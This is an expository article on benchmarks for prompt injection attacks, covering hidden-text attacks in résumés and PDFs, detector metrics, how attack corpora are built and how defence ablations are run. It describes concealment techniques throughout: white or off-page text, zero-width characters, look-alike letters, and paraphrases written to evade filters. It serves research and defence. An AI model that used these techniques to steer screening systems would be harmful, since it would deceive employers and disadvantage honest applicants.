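# Attack benchmarks built from published techniques: realism, reproducibility and what they can measure

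## What a labelled attack benchmark is and where its examples come from

A labelled attack benchmark is a set of examples, each marked as an attack or as harmless. Researchers use it to measure how well a system withstands attacks or how well a defensive program recognises them. Antivirus testers used such sets in the early 1990s. Many newer benchmarks cover attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants. These attacks consist of ordinary text that someone has put where a model will read it.

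For example, an employer uses a language model to sort résumés, and an applicant adds a row of extra skills in white text on the white page at the end of a PDF. A recruiter who opens the file can't see the added skills, but the model receives them with the rest of the résumé. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found files like this among résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They also found résumés with an order to the model in tiny type at the foot of the page.

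The two readers get different documents because a PDF file is largely a list of commands to draw characters at a given position, in a given font, size and colour. A PDF viewer follows the whole command, so white text on a white page is invisible, but a text-extraction program keeps the characters and drops the colour. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists many other ways to produce this difference, such as text behind an image, text beyond the edge of the page, fully transparent text, and fonts whose character codes do not match the shapes they draw. What reaches the model also depends on the software that processes the file. Murray found that a common extraction tool missed text outside a page's outermost boundary, but that such text still reached ChatGPT.

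The applicant's trick is a prompt injection, which is text someone adds to a language model's input to steer the model against the intention of its user or operator. The résumé is the carrier document, the added text is the payload, and the white lettering is the concealment technique. A payload that tells the model what to do is an instruction injection. The list of skills is a data injection, because it contains no command, only content meant to change the result. Either can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text together, with no reliable boundary between them.

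Hidden text is not always an attack. When Zhang and colleagues checked their findings by hand, some of it turned out to be decoration or watermark fragments left by conversion software. They counted a case only if the text was really in the file, was invisible or hard to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to manipulate automated screening. The last condition requires judging a stranger's intention, and labelling any real document requires a similar judgement.

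### Measures of detection and of success

A detector is a program that labels a document as attack or harmless. Most detectors compute a score and flag every document above a chosen threshold, and a test of one produces four counts. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested a detector on 2,919 PDF files that they had generated themselves, 973 of them with a hidden payload:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
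|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 971 | 2 | 973 |
| Harmless | 78 | 1,868 | 1,946 |
| Total | 1,049 | 1,870 | 2,919 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 971 of 973, or 99.8%. Recall alone means little, because a program that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the detector flags, here 78 of 1,946, or 4.0%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are attacks, here 971 of 1,049, or 92.6%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.96 here.

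Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on prevalence, the share of all documents that contain an attack. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Prevalence was one third in the test above, but about 1% among the real résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined. At 1%, 10,000 documents would contain 100 attacks. The same detector would flag nearly all of them, along with roughly 397 harmless files, so its precision would fall to about 20%. This estimate assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for real PDFs as for generated ones, which would need to be checked.

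The false-positive rate depends on which harmless documents the testers chose. Thienpreecha and Subramanian included matched benign documents, which are harmless files made from the same carrier as an attack and altered in a similar way, so that only the attack distinguishes the two. On just the 973 attacks and their 973 matched files, the detector classified 95.9% correctly. If the threshold was the same in both tests, nearly all of the 78 false alarms must have been on the matched files. The false-positive rate would then be about 8% on those files and close to zero on the untouched originals, and the 4.0% would be the average of these two very different rates.

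These numbers don't measure whether an attack would have worked. That requires running the target system to find the attack success rate, the share of attacks that change the system's behaviour as the attacker intended. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that produce compliance documents, describes a simple method in which the payloads instruct the model to insert a fixed phrase and a program searches the output for it. This method would miss a data injection, which contains no such instruction. *ResumeShield* (2026), a résumé benchmark, compares the model's decisions on the same résumé with and without the payload. An attack counts as successful if the model followed an injected instruction, the score rose by more than a set margin, or the verdict moved to the most favourable class.

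An attack's success rate depends on the target as well as the attack. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected payloads from real web pages and ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance reached 8% among the smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, but dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup. A detector with excellent recall may therefore be catching attacks that would have failed anyway, and the few it misses may be the ones that would have worked.

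### Who chose the attack, and why

In a constructed benchmark, researchers make the attacks themselves from published techniques. *ResumeShield* is a typical case. It uses a program to generate synthetic résumés and embed payloads in some of them by one of nine techniques. The researchers choose the carrier, the wording, the concealment and the technique mix, which is the share of each technique in the set. They know every label because they put the attacks in. Some of the clean résumés contain web markup, which no applicant would think to add, so that a detector cannot treat markup as a sign of attack. Otherwise markup would be a shortcut, a trace of how the benchmark was made that lets a detector score well without recognising attacks. A second family of payloads avoids wording that the detector recognises. It imitates an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the attack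 in response, but the researchers had to guess what such a person would write.

An in-the-wild corpus consists of attacks that people made for their own purposes, such as getting a job interview, and that researchers later found. Website owners have a wider range of aims, and some of them are not malicious. Of the 15,387 instances that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, more than 4,000 were meant to keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, and only 48 promoted a job candidate. Nobody selected these attacks for difficulty or variety, and their makers did not label them.

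Competitions fall between the two. Participants write the attacks, often with great persistence and against a live system, as in LLMail-Inject, a contest to subvert an email assistant. But the organisers choose the target and define what counts as winning. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) criticises the data from one such contest, HackAPrompt, for this reason, noting that a large part of its 602,000 unlabelled entries try to make a model print one particular boast. HiddenLayer sells security products and is developing its own detector, so it benefits from finding fault with public test data. The objection is still sound, because contest data shows how people attack when they are given a goal but provides little evidence of which goals attackers choose.

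### Two borderline cases

A web crawl can pick up researchers' demonstrations and the many pages that only quote attacks. Murray traces the threat of hidden prompts in documents to one such demonstration. In March 2023, a researcher named Riedl put white text on his personal website that caused Microsoft's Bing to give false information about him. When Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection phrases, most of the first matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles. In such cases, Khodayari and colleagues counted a text if it acted as an instruction to a model, and left it out if the page merely quoted, described or explained it.

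By that rule, an article about attacks is harmless and Riedl's page is an attack. The rule works well enough for telling pages that use an attack from pages that quote one, but it does not show the author's purpose. Google's analysts concluded that a page that tried to extract data was its author's experiment, and they thought the same of many pages with destructive commands. Such a page is in the wild in the sense that anyone's model may encounter it. As evidence of what attackers want, however, it belongs with the constructed examples, because its author wrote it to see whether the attack was possible. Researchers can seldom tell from a crawl whether a page was written as a demonstration, so a web corpus probably contains an unknown number of them.

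An article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is even harder to label. It quotes real attacks and opens with a notice telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands below. The quotations are harmless under the rule, but the notice is plainly an instruction to a model. It is a prompt injection only if it works against the reader's intention, and for most readers it does not.

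The reverse problem arises when researchers copy a real payload into a synthetic document. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) starts from 2,000 existing attacks for each model it tests. Where a text has no clear boundary between task and outside content, the paper places it unchanged inside a fixed artificial task. Even if every text had come from a real attacker, the result would be a constructed example, because the researchers chose the surroundings and how often each kind of text appears. Such an example can test whether a detector recognises authentic wording, but not whether it would have found that wording on page three of a real résumé, in the position and colour the applicant chose.

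Claims that attacks are authentic are also hard to verify. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) takes 8,423 of its attacks from one public dataset, and 676 and 126 from two others that it describes as drawn from real deployments. The rest come from templates. HiddenLayer describes the smallest of these sources, a collection from the company deepset, as mostly attempts to provoke politically biased speech. These texts could still be authentic, but they are very different from what job applicants write. Documentation for a mixed set like this needs to give the origin of the payload, the carrier and the technique mix separately.

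### The origin of "in the wild"

The distinction comes from antivirus testing. Gordon, in *What is Wild?* (IBM, around 1997), traces the phrase "in the wild" to informal use by her colleague Dave Chess in 1990 or 1991. Testers then mostly ranked products by how many viruses they detected in a "zoo", a laboratory collection of viruses, most of which had never spread. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reported in *Computer Viruses* that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known DOS viruses had appeared in real incidents among the several hundred thousand computers IBM monitored, and that ten viruses accounted for over two thirds of a year's incidents. In 1993 the researcher Joe Wells had started the WildList, which admitted a virus to its main section once two or more contributors had reported it. This brought tests closer to real infections, but the list had biases. Wells (1997) warned in *The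 WildList* that it showed which viruses were circulating but not how common they were. Bontchev, in *The WildList—Still Useful?*, added that users mostly reported viruses their software handled badly. He recounts that after one vendor switched off its removal routine for a virus many believed extinct, reports of it began to arrive. By 2007, according to *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList* (2007), researchers and testers at a workshop in Reykjavik agreed almost unanimously that the list no longer measured how well a product protected its users.

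Research on prompt injection has so far relied mainly on attacks made for testing. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies typically used synthetic benchmarks, with only scattered reports of real incidents for comparison. This raises the question of what we can conclude about real attacks from these benchmarks.

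## How published techniques are turned into labelled examples

Researchers usually list attack techniques from papers and incident reports, reduce each technique to settings that a program can vary, and choose carriers and payloads. They then discard combinations that make no sense, insert the payloads, check the files, label them, and divide them into training and test sets. Thienpreecha and Subramanian followed all of these steps to make CrackedPDFs, a corpus of 29,322 PDF files, 9,774 of which contain a hidden payload. Other researchers made different choices at almost every step, and these choices determine what "attack" and "harmless" mean in the finished dataset.

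### From a technique to its settings

Published lists of techniques are easy to find. *Invisible Ink*, Wermelinger's (2025) presentation for the PDF Association, covers some of the same hiding methods as Murray's list. It also points out that a blunt order to discard the other candidates is easy to detect, and that applicants have subtler options, such as padding their experience or embellishing their job titles. Research papers supply further techniques. Thienpreecha and Subramanian name Murray's work as the closest to their own, and they review studies of hidden web comments and manipulated fonts. They cite security companies' reports as evidence of the threat, but do not treat them as equal to peer-reviewed work.

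In *RAPIDS*, Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), who work at the job site Indeed, sorted résumé payloads by their wording rather than their concealment. They used five categories: blunt commands, false claims of authority, rewritten job requirements, appeals to sympathy, and commands in the form of code or database queries. They cite an earlier paper for each category, and they also took their methods for disguising the text, such as encodings and look-alike letters, from the literature.

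A published technique is often a single demonstration, but a benchmark needs many files, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian broke the techniques down into separate settings. Placement can be off the page, near the margin or inside the page. Rendering can be an invisible text mode, a tiny font, white text or low-contrast text. The structural setting puts the payload in a new content stream, which is a list of drawing commands, or in an existing one that the program modifies. The payload can be written to extract the system's instructions, suppress refusals, leak data, manipulate tools or steer a summary. White text on a white page is one of many possible combinations. Thienpreecha and Subramanian added separate attack families for techniques that do not fit these settings, such as acrostics, in which the initial letters spell out the message.

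Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used a smaller grid for résumé screening, combining four kinds of content (commands, invisible keywords, fabricated experience and altered job requirements) with four positions in the candidate's profile to make 16 attacks. With a full grid like this, researchers can tell whether an attack fails because of its content or its position. The grid also includes combinations that attackers may never have used.

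Other combinations would not hide the payload, such as ordinary black text in the middle of a page, so the CrackedPDFs program removes or modifies them. It then gives the remaining combinations equal quotas, so that their counts differ by at most one. Equal quotas make techniques easy to compare, but they do not estimate how often attackers use each one. Augey and colleagues instead made half of their payloads blunt commands, because these were the most common attacks in the real résumés they reviewed. They divided the other half equally among the remaining four categories, so only part of their mix is based on observed attacks.

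### Carriers and payloads

The CrackedPDFs carriers are 4,983 synthetic one-page documents. A program assembled them from fourteen templates in six families: academic handouts, business memos, worksheets and forms, policy notices, invoices and receipts, and syllabuses. The text came from banks of prewritten snippets, not from a language model. The program varied page size, margins, density, columns, tables, headers, footers and typeface (one of five) to prevent a detector from relying on recognising one template. It also varied the use of small text, so small type alone does not mark a file as an attack. It rejected duplicates and blank pages, and recorded the random seed for each document.

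The makers of synthetic carriers know everything in them, but real documents vary far more than fourteen templates can. Mu and colleagues wanted authentic material, so they obtained 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements through the data company Bright Data. They did not use existing résumé collections because most lacked matching job descriptions and many had doubtful origins. They used a language model to measure the similarity between profiles and jobs, assigned each profile to its five closest jobs, and dropped pairs whose similarity was below 0.5. This left 699 jobs with an average of 5.68 applicants each.

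The pairing affects the results as well as the realism. In this benchmark the screening model rates a candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, with values of 0, 1 and 2. For a job *J*, an original résumé *R* and an altered résumé *R′*, the effect of the attack is

Δ = level(*f*(*J*, *R′*)) − level(*f*(*J*, *R*)),

where *f* is the model's rating. The attack succeeds if Δ is greater than zero. A candidate whom the model already considers a strong match cannot rise any further, so an applicant pool with many strong matches leaves fewer opportunities for success, however good the payloads are.

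Augey and colleagues used text extracted from the PDFs of 20,000 real résumés, with personal details removed. Because the résumés are proprietary, the team published the payloads but not the finished documents. Outside researchers can therefore check the wording of the attacks but cannot reconstruct the dataset exactly.

For AI agents, which act by calling external tools, the carrier is often the text that a tool returns. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) takes such text from two existing agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo already has places for attacks, but τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline customer service, does not. The paper adds one in the product names in a shop's catalogue, because outside sellers write these names on a marketplace. It is sensible to check for any carrier whether an attacker could plausibly write there, because if not, a successful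 attack reveals little about the risk.

Payloads can be partly authentic too. Augey and colleagues collected 737 distinct blunt commands from real résumés and wrote about ten examples by hand for each of the other four categories. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to expand these seeds into 10,000 statements in batches of ten, giving it three randomly chosen seeds for each batch. The model also had to estimate how likely each statement was, which was intended to produce less typical wording.

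The expansion was much greater in some categories than in others. About 5,000 blunt commands came from 737 real seeds, or about seven per seed. Each of the other categories has about 1,250 statements from some ten handwritten seeds, or about 125 per seed. Half of the payloads therefore derive from the words of actual applicants and half from about 40 examples the researchers wrote, so the total of 10,000 is a poor measure of how many independent ideas the dataset contains.

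### Insertion and verification

The CrackedPDFs program inserts a payload by copying a base document and adding drawing commands to its page. These commands set the text's rendering mode, colour, font, size and coordinates, then write the payload. The program does not add the payload to the document's logical structure tree, the outline of headings and paragraphs that accessibility software uses, so a tool that read only this tree would probably miss the attack.

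The program also wraps each payload in a fixed marker that resembles a system policy, and adds a sample identifier and a code for the type of message. These additions make verification easy, because a program can search for an exact string instead of judging whether a sentence looks like an attack. But no real attacker would include them, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the known markers from the text before giving it to their main detector. A simple text classifier given text with such traces achieved a perfect score.

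A pair of files passes verification only if the marker is absent from the harmless file and present in the raw drawing commands of the injected one. At least two extraction methods must also run. Another program then renders the page as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it to check that the payload is hidden as intended.

These checks have limits. A payload in the raw commands may never reach a model if the extraction software drops it, as Murray observed with text outside a page's outermost boundary. OCR, used as a substitute for a human reader, might miss faint text that an attentive person would notice, and the paper describes no check by people.

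Even a search for the exact attack string can lead a benchmark to label attacked output as harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* places AgentDojo's standard attacks in the test environment, then repeats the correct tool calls for each task, without running a language model, to get the text an agent would have received. AgentDojo's formatting moves the line breaks in longer payloads, so a search for the original string can miss the attack.

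Augey and colleagues inserted each payload at a random position in the résumé text, sometimes in the middle of a word. Random placement prevents a detector from learning that attacks always come at the end. An applicant could split words in the same way by hiding tiny or white letters between visible ones, but the paper gives no figures on how often real applicants do this. The payloads were also not tailored to the résumés around them. Augey and colleagues propose matching them to the candidate's profession and writing style in future work, which would make the test harder.

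### Harmless counterparts and the split

CrackedPDFs contains exactly twice as many harmless files as attacks, 19,548 against 9,774. This fits a design with one clean original and one matched benign document for each attack, and the test set has the same proportions. But there are only 4,983 base documents, so if every attack has its own clean original, about half of the 9,774 clean originals must repeat a base document used by another. The harmless files would then provide less independent evidence than the same number of distinct documents.

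The paper does not specify what the program changes to make the matched benign documents, and different changes would test different abilities. If the benign document contains hidden text with innocent wording, a detector has to tell the two hidden texts apart by meaning. If it contains only an additional empty content stream, a detector can identify the attack just by finding hidden text. Detectors given only the files' structure performed poorly, which suggests that the benign documents share much of the attacks' structure, but this is indirect evidence.

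*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. It includes harmless overlays, such as interface tips, status banners and marketing messages, at the same three positions as the attacks. It reports AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen altered example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was 0.998 for attacks visible on the screen and 0.537 for the harmless overlays, so the probe barely distinguished the overlays from clean screens.

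This looks like good evidence that the probe recognises attacks and not just overlays, and the gap easily exceeded the 0.20 specified in advance. But the paper notes that the harmless overlays matched the attacks only in geometry, not in how much readable text they contained or how closely they resembled instructions. The probe may therefore respond to conspicuous text in general. Ruling this out would require harmless overlays that match the attacks in both respects. The NotInject benchmark addresses a related problem by collecting harmless text that contains words typical of prompt injections. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) applies this idea to email, because a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may appear strong while blocking many legitimate messages.

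After labelling the files, researchers split them so that a detector is not tested on files it was trained on. Thienpreecha and Subramanian put 23,766 files in the training set and 2,637 in a validation set, and kept the rest for the test. They kept all files from one base document in the same set, because a detector could otherwise memorise a document in training and recognise its altered copy in the test. They did not separate templates or types of payload in this way, so the main test contains new documents made by methods that also appear in training.

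Augey and colleagues used 60% of their résumés for training, 15% for testing and 25% for a final holdout set. In the first two sets, they disguised payloads with look-alike letters and invisible characters. In the holdout set, they instead used two text encodings and inserted small characters. All three sets also include undisguised payloads. This tests whether a detector can handle new disguises, but the wording of the payloads is less independent across the sets. The paper does not describe keeping statements generated from the same handwritten seed together in one set. Each seed produced about 125 statements, so close variants almost certainly appear in both the training and evaluation data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* avoids this risk in its main results on one benchmark by dividing the attacks themselves into halves and testing only on the held-out half.

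### ResumeShield and its simulated screener

CrackedPDFs tests whether a detector can find a payload. *ResumeShield*, by the independent researcher Jay Barach, also tests whether the payload changes a hiring decision. Its corpus is small, with 32 clean résumés and 72 that contain an attack. The 104 résumés average 462 characters. Six of the nine techniques hide text through styling, markup or metadata: background-coloured text, zero font size, hidden elements, text positioned off the canvas, comments and metadata fields. The others are zero-width characters, look-alike letters and plain visible text. Each technique appears in eight résumés, four with documented phrasings and four with Barach's evasive paraphrases.

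Barach compares two ways of preparing a résumé for the screening model. The undefended pipeline extracts all the text it can find and appends it directly to the employer's instructions. The defended pipeline first applies three filters, which remove anything a browser would not display, undo character disguises, and redact phrases that match known commands. It then places the remaining text between two markers, called a fence. The employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything inside the fence as data and never follow commands in it.

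For an injected résumé *d* and its clean counterpart *c*, the benchmark's three-part test of success can be written as

success(*d*) = obeyed(*d*) or *s*(*d*) > *s*(*c*) + δ or promoted(*d*),

where *s* is the screening score out of 100, δ is 10, and "promoted" means a move to the most favourable verdict. Barach describes the measure as counting an attack only when the outcome changes, but the formula is slightly looser. Obedience alone is enough, so a command to give top marks would count even if the candidate would have received them anyway.

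By this measure, all 72 attacks succeeded against the undefended pipeline and none succeeded against the defended one. The test used no language model. The default screener is a short program that divides the prompt into the employer's instructions, the fenced résumé and any leftover text. It undoes character disguises in the leftover text, then searches that text, but never the fenced résumé, for commands from a prepared list. If it finds one, it returns a score of 100 and advances the candidate. Otherwise it scores the résumé on merit.

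Both results follow almost directly from these rules. The undefended pipeline leaves the payload outside any fence, where the program executes every command on its list, and that list covers the payloads in the corpus. The defended pipeline puts whatever passes the filters inside the fence, where the program cannot execute any commands. Short of a software error, the success rate had to fall from 100% to 0%. Barach acknowledges that the simulated model is the principal threat to the study's validity. A commercial model without special training would still follow some commands inside a fence, so the real success rate would be above zero.

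In experiments with real language models, Mu and colleagues found attack success rates above 80% for some types of attack. Their prompt-based defences reduced attacks by only 10.1% and increased false rejections by 12.5%. Additional training of the model reduced attacks by 15.4%, and combining the two approaches reduced them by 26.3%. The figures are not directly comparable with Barach's because the defences and payloads differ, but they make it doubtful that instructions in a prompt can reliably separate commands from data.

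Barach uses the simulation as an automatic check on changes to the software because it runs offline, costs nothing and always gives the same result. The check rejects any change after which the defence no longer reduces attack success by a set amount. This can reveal that a programmer has broken the fence, but not how well the fence works with a real model.

Barach also switched off parts of the defence to see what each contributes, a method known as ablation. The paper reports only the overall rates, but the design of the corpus suggests which attacks lie behind them:

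| Defence | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Attacks that would explain the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72 | All |
| Redaction of known commands | 61.1% | 44 | 36 paraphrases and 8 documented phrasings with disguised characters |
| Removal of undisplayed content | 33.3% | 24 | All attacks using zero-width characters, look-alike letters or plain text |
| All three filters | 16.7% | 12 | The paraphrases among those 24 |
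| Fence only | 0% | 0 | None |
| Filters and fence | 0% | 0 | None |

Three of the nine techniques survive the removal of undisplayed content, and half of the payloads are paraphrases, so one third times one half gives exactly the 16.7% observed. If this explanation is right, that figure reflects the mix of techniques. The filters would have stopped everything in a corpus of only white text and hidden comments, and nothing in a corpus of visible paraphrases.

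Barach argues that the fence should still be more effective than the filters on real systems, even if the exact numbers differ. But this ranking rests on the same assumption about the fence. If a real model obeyed every command outside the fence and a share *q* of those inside it, the fence alone would leave a share *q* of attacks effective. The share for the filters is one sixth, so they would do better whenever *q* exceeded 16.7%.

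The finding about undisplayed content is more reliable, because text that the software removes before the model sees it cannot influence any model, real or simulated. For six of the nine techniques, extracting only what a browser would display removes the payload regardless of its wording. In the ablation, redacting known phrases also failed against simple paraphrases, although Barach wrote them with knowledge of the filter.

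The benchmark's detector, which is separate from these filters, flagged 68 of the 72 attacks and none of the 32 clean résumés. All four misses were paraphrases in plain visible text. Barach concludes that attackers face a dilemma, because the detector can catch a hidden payload and a recruiter can see a visible one. This is reasonable, but it only holds for hiding methods that the detector knows. Barach wrote both the attacks and the detector, and the first version does not handle PDFs, where an applicant could put text behind an image or outside the page. The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because even if the 32 clean résumés were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%.

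### Four things a label can assert

When a benchmark labels an example as an attack, the label can assert that someone inserted the text, that the text is concealed from human readers, that it was meant to manipulate, or that it works. Construction does not establish all four equally well:

| Benchmark | Inserted | Concealed | Meant to manipulate | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrackedPDFs | Checked by extraction | Checked by rendering and OCR | Set by the authors' choice of payload | Not tested |
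| *ResumeShield* | Recorded by the generator | True of some techniques | Set by the author's choice of payload | Tested on a simulated screener |
| *RAPIDS* | Recorded at insertion | Lost in plain text | Partly inherited from real seeds | Not tested |
| Mu and colleagues | Recorded at insertion | Assumed from the markup | Set by the authors' choice of payload | Tested on language models |

Constructed examples are most reliably labelled when an attack has been inserted, provided that the payload survives later processing. The claim that a harmless example contains no attack is only as reliable as its carrier. That claim is reliable for CrackedPDFs, whose generator wrote every word, and for the clean tool outputs in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, which come from an environment without any attacks, but it is less reliable when the carriers are real.

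Augey and colleagues added payloads to randomly chosen résumés and labelled the rest harmless. They do not describe checking for attacks that applicants had already inserted. Their monitoring of Indeed's uploads suggests that at least 0.01% of résumés contain one, which would mean about one mislabelled document among some 9,000. At 1%, roughly the rate among hireEZ's résumés, about 90 would be mislabelled. Even 90 would have little effect on measured recall, but they could matter for a detector with very few false alarms, because some of those apparent false alarms would be correct detections.

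Concealment depends on who is looking and with what software. CrackedPDFs comes closest to establishing it, because its program renders the page and examines the image. The question does not arise in *RAPIDS*, because plain text has no colour or position on a page. Zero-width characters and look-alike letters hide a command from a program that searches for exact words, but without additional styling a recruiter would still see it. *ResumeShield* nevertheless presents them as ways to make a payload invisible to a reviewer. A sentence remains legible when a few Greek or Cyrillic letters replace Latin ones, and invisible characters between letters do not hide the letters.

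Researchers who construct a payload know the intention behind it, which is an advantage for data injections. When Mu and colleagues add fabricated experience to a profile, they know it is false, whereas someone who finds the same line in a stranger's résumé would have to investigate. The intention is less certain when a language model writes the payloads. Augey and colleagues checked 250 generated statements without seeing their labels and assigned 247 to the intended category. This confirms that the model followed the categories, but doesn't show that a real applicant would write such a sentence. They also found that some short phrases are inherently ambiguous, such as a three-word plea to be hired, from a real résumé, which could be a sincere request or an attempt to command a machine.

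Harmless labels also involve assumptions about intention. *PIDS-Bench* takes harmless examples from four public collections of requests and instructions for chatbots, and adds others from templates. A language model, instructed to preserve meaning, rewrote each collected text one to three times, and each new version inherited the original's label. *PIDS-Bench* acknowledges that some wrong labels or suspicious phrases may remain, because nobody audited every original. The collections include harmless instructions, so the presence of an instruction cannot define an attack. The label depends on who wrote the text and where the model encountered it. A user who asks a chatbot to ignore the previous draft is giving a legitimate order, but the same sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice may be an attack.

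Building an attack from a published technique does not show that it works. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not run their payloads against a language model, so a file in CrackedPDFs can be correctly labelled as an attack and still be harmless in practice. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* separates six outcomes for each submission to the LLMail-Inject contest: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the attack bypassed the defence, whether the assistant called the tool, whether the destination was correct, whether the content was correct, and whether the attack achieved all of these at once. Only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second fully succeeded.

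A detector trained to recognise manipulation should flag nearly all of these submissions, while one trained to predict success should flag fewer than one in a hundred. Accuracy is a misleading measure for the second task, because a program that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time without identifying any successful attacks.

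## How attacks are collected from real documents

Researchers find attacks in real documents by searching with a filter, usually a program, and then deciding which results look like deliberate manipulation. The resulting corpus leaves out any real attack that the filter misses or a reviewer rejects.

The filter affects the technique mix as well as the number of attacks. Suppose that a set of documents contains 900 lists of hidden keywords and 100 hidden orders to the model, and that a filter finds 10% of the lists and 90% of the orders. The corpus will contain 90 of each, so they will look equally common. In general, if *N*ᵢ attacks use technique *i* and the filter has recall *r*ᵢ for that technique, its share of the corpus is

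*N*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *N*ⱼ*r*ⱼ.

Researchers could correct for this if they knew the filter's recall for each technique. But to estimate recall, they have to examine documents the filter did not flag, which takes far more work than checking the ones it did.

### Two detectors for hidden text in résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from which hireEZ had removed personal details. Of these, 83,277, dated July 2024 to November 2025, came from a product that matches applicants with jobs. The other 113,405, dated July 2019 to December 2025, came from several applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store applications.

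The team built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first uses four rules about appearance to flag text smaller than 4 points, text in nearly the same colour as its background, regions whose pixels hardly vary in brightness, and regions where almost no pixels differ from the background. About 2% of résumés contain such text. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as attempted manipulation or an accident. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives a model that can read images both the rendered pages and the extracted text, and asks which text appears only in the extraction. Both detectors used GPT-5.

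Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The remaining quarter dropped out, mostly because the image comparison exceeded its time limit on long or complicated files. They then checked samples by hand:

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Attacks among those checked | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 | 517 |
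| Only the rule-based detector | 276 | 100 | 60 | 166 |
| Only the image comparison | 85 | 85 | 41 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | Unknown |

The last column multiplies each group's size by the share of attacks in its sample, which gives about 720 attacks among the flagged résumés. The same method gives a precision of 86.1% for the rule-based detector and 92.7% for the image comparison. The image comparison sometimes reported plainly visible text as hidden.

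Reviewers had to infer the applicant's intention from the fact that the text was hidden and relevant to hiring. That inference is reasonable for a long list of skills in white type, but less conclusive for a single old job description, which the applicant might have turned white instead of deleting. The paper gives no figures on how often reviewers agreed about intention.

### How many attacks both detectors missed

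The manual check found no attacks among 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that missed attacks are rare, while acknowledging that it does not prove there are none. The sample is too small to show even that missed attacks are rare. If a share *q* of the unflagged résumés contained attacks, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when *q* exceeds about 3%. Since 3% of 61,151 is about 1,800, the check is compatible with between zero and about 1,800 missed attacks. The upper figure is two and a half times the number the detectors found, and would give the two detectors together a recall of only 29%.

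A larger sample would have narrowed this range. If about 250 checks had found no attacks, that would have shown, with the same confidence, that the detectors found more attacks than they missed. Lowering the upper limit to 100 missed attacks would have taken about 1,800 checks, each comparing a whole résumé with its extracted text.

A more selective check would have taken less work. If the rules pick out about 2% of résumés, they selected roughly 1,200 of the 62,029, and GPT-5 dismissed the hidden text in about 450 of these as accidental. Missed attacks are most likely to be in this group, but it makes up less than 1% of the unflagged résumés, so a random sample of 100 would probably include at most one of them. Checking 100 résumés from this group would have tested GPT-5's judgement of whether hidden text was intentional, which the random sample hardly did.

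The overlap between the two detectors gives another estimate of the number of attacks, by a method ecologists use to count animals. The rule-based detector caught 517 of the 558 attacks that the image comparison found, or 93%. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the rule-based detector would also have caught about 93% of all attacks. Its estimated 683 true detections would then imply a total of about 737, with 13 missed by both. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors look for text that software extracts and people cannot see, and both rely on GPT-5 to classify what is suspicious. Both would miss attacks that GPT-5 tends to classify as harmless, so the number missed by both is probably above 13.

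For the full collection, Zhang and colleagues used only the rule-based detector, which cost about $20 to run, compared with about $2,680 for the image comparison. It flagged 2,030 résumés: 993 from the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%). The figure of about 1%, which they describe as a conservative lower bound, comes from these counts, but the counts include false alarms. At the measured precision, about 1,750 would be real attacks, or 0.9% of all résumés. Nobody measured precision separately on the older set.

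A count of flagged documents is a lower bound only if the detector misses more attacks than it wrongly flags. On the 62,029 résumés, the rule-based detector wrongly flagged about 110 and missed 41 attacks that the image comparison found. Its count is therefore too low only if about 70 or more attacks escaped both detectors. That is quite possible among 61,151 documents, but the manual check does not establish it. The evidence supports a prevalence of around 1%, perhaps as high as 4%, for attacks that depend on hidden text.

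### Types of attack and changes over time

A language model sorted the flagged text by type. Data injections made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems, most often as lists of skills. That leaves about 140 instruction injections in nearly 200,000 résumés. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden lists of skills work more reliably for the applicant, because many screening systems first split a résumé into fields and match keywords, a process that would discard an instruction.

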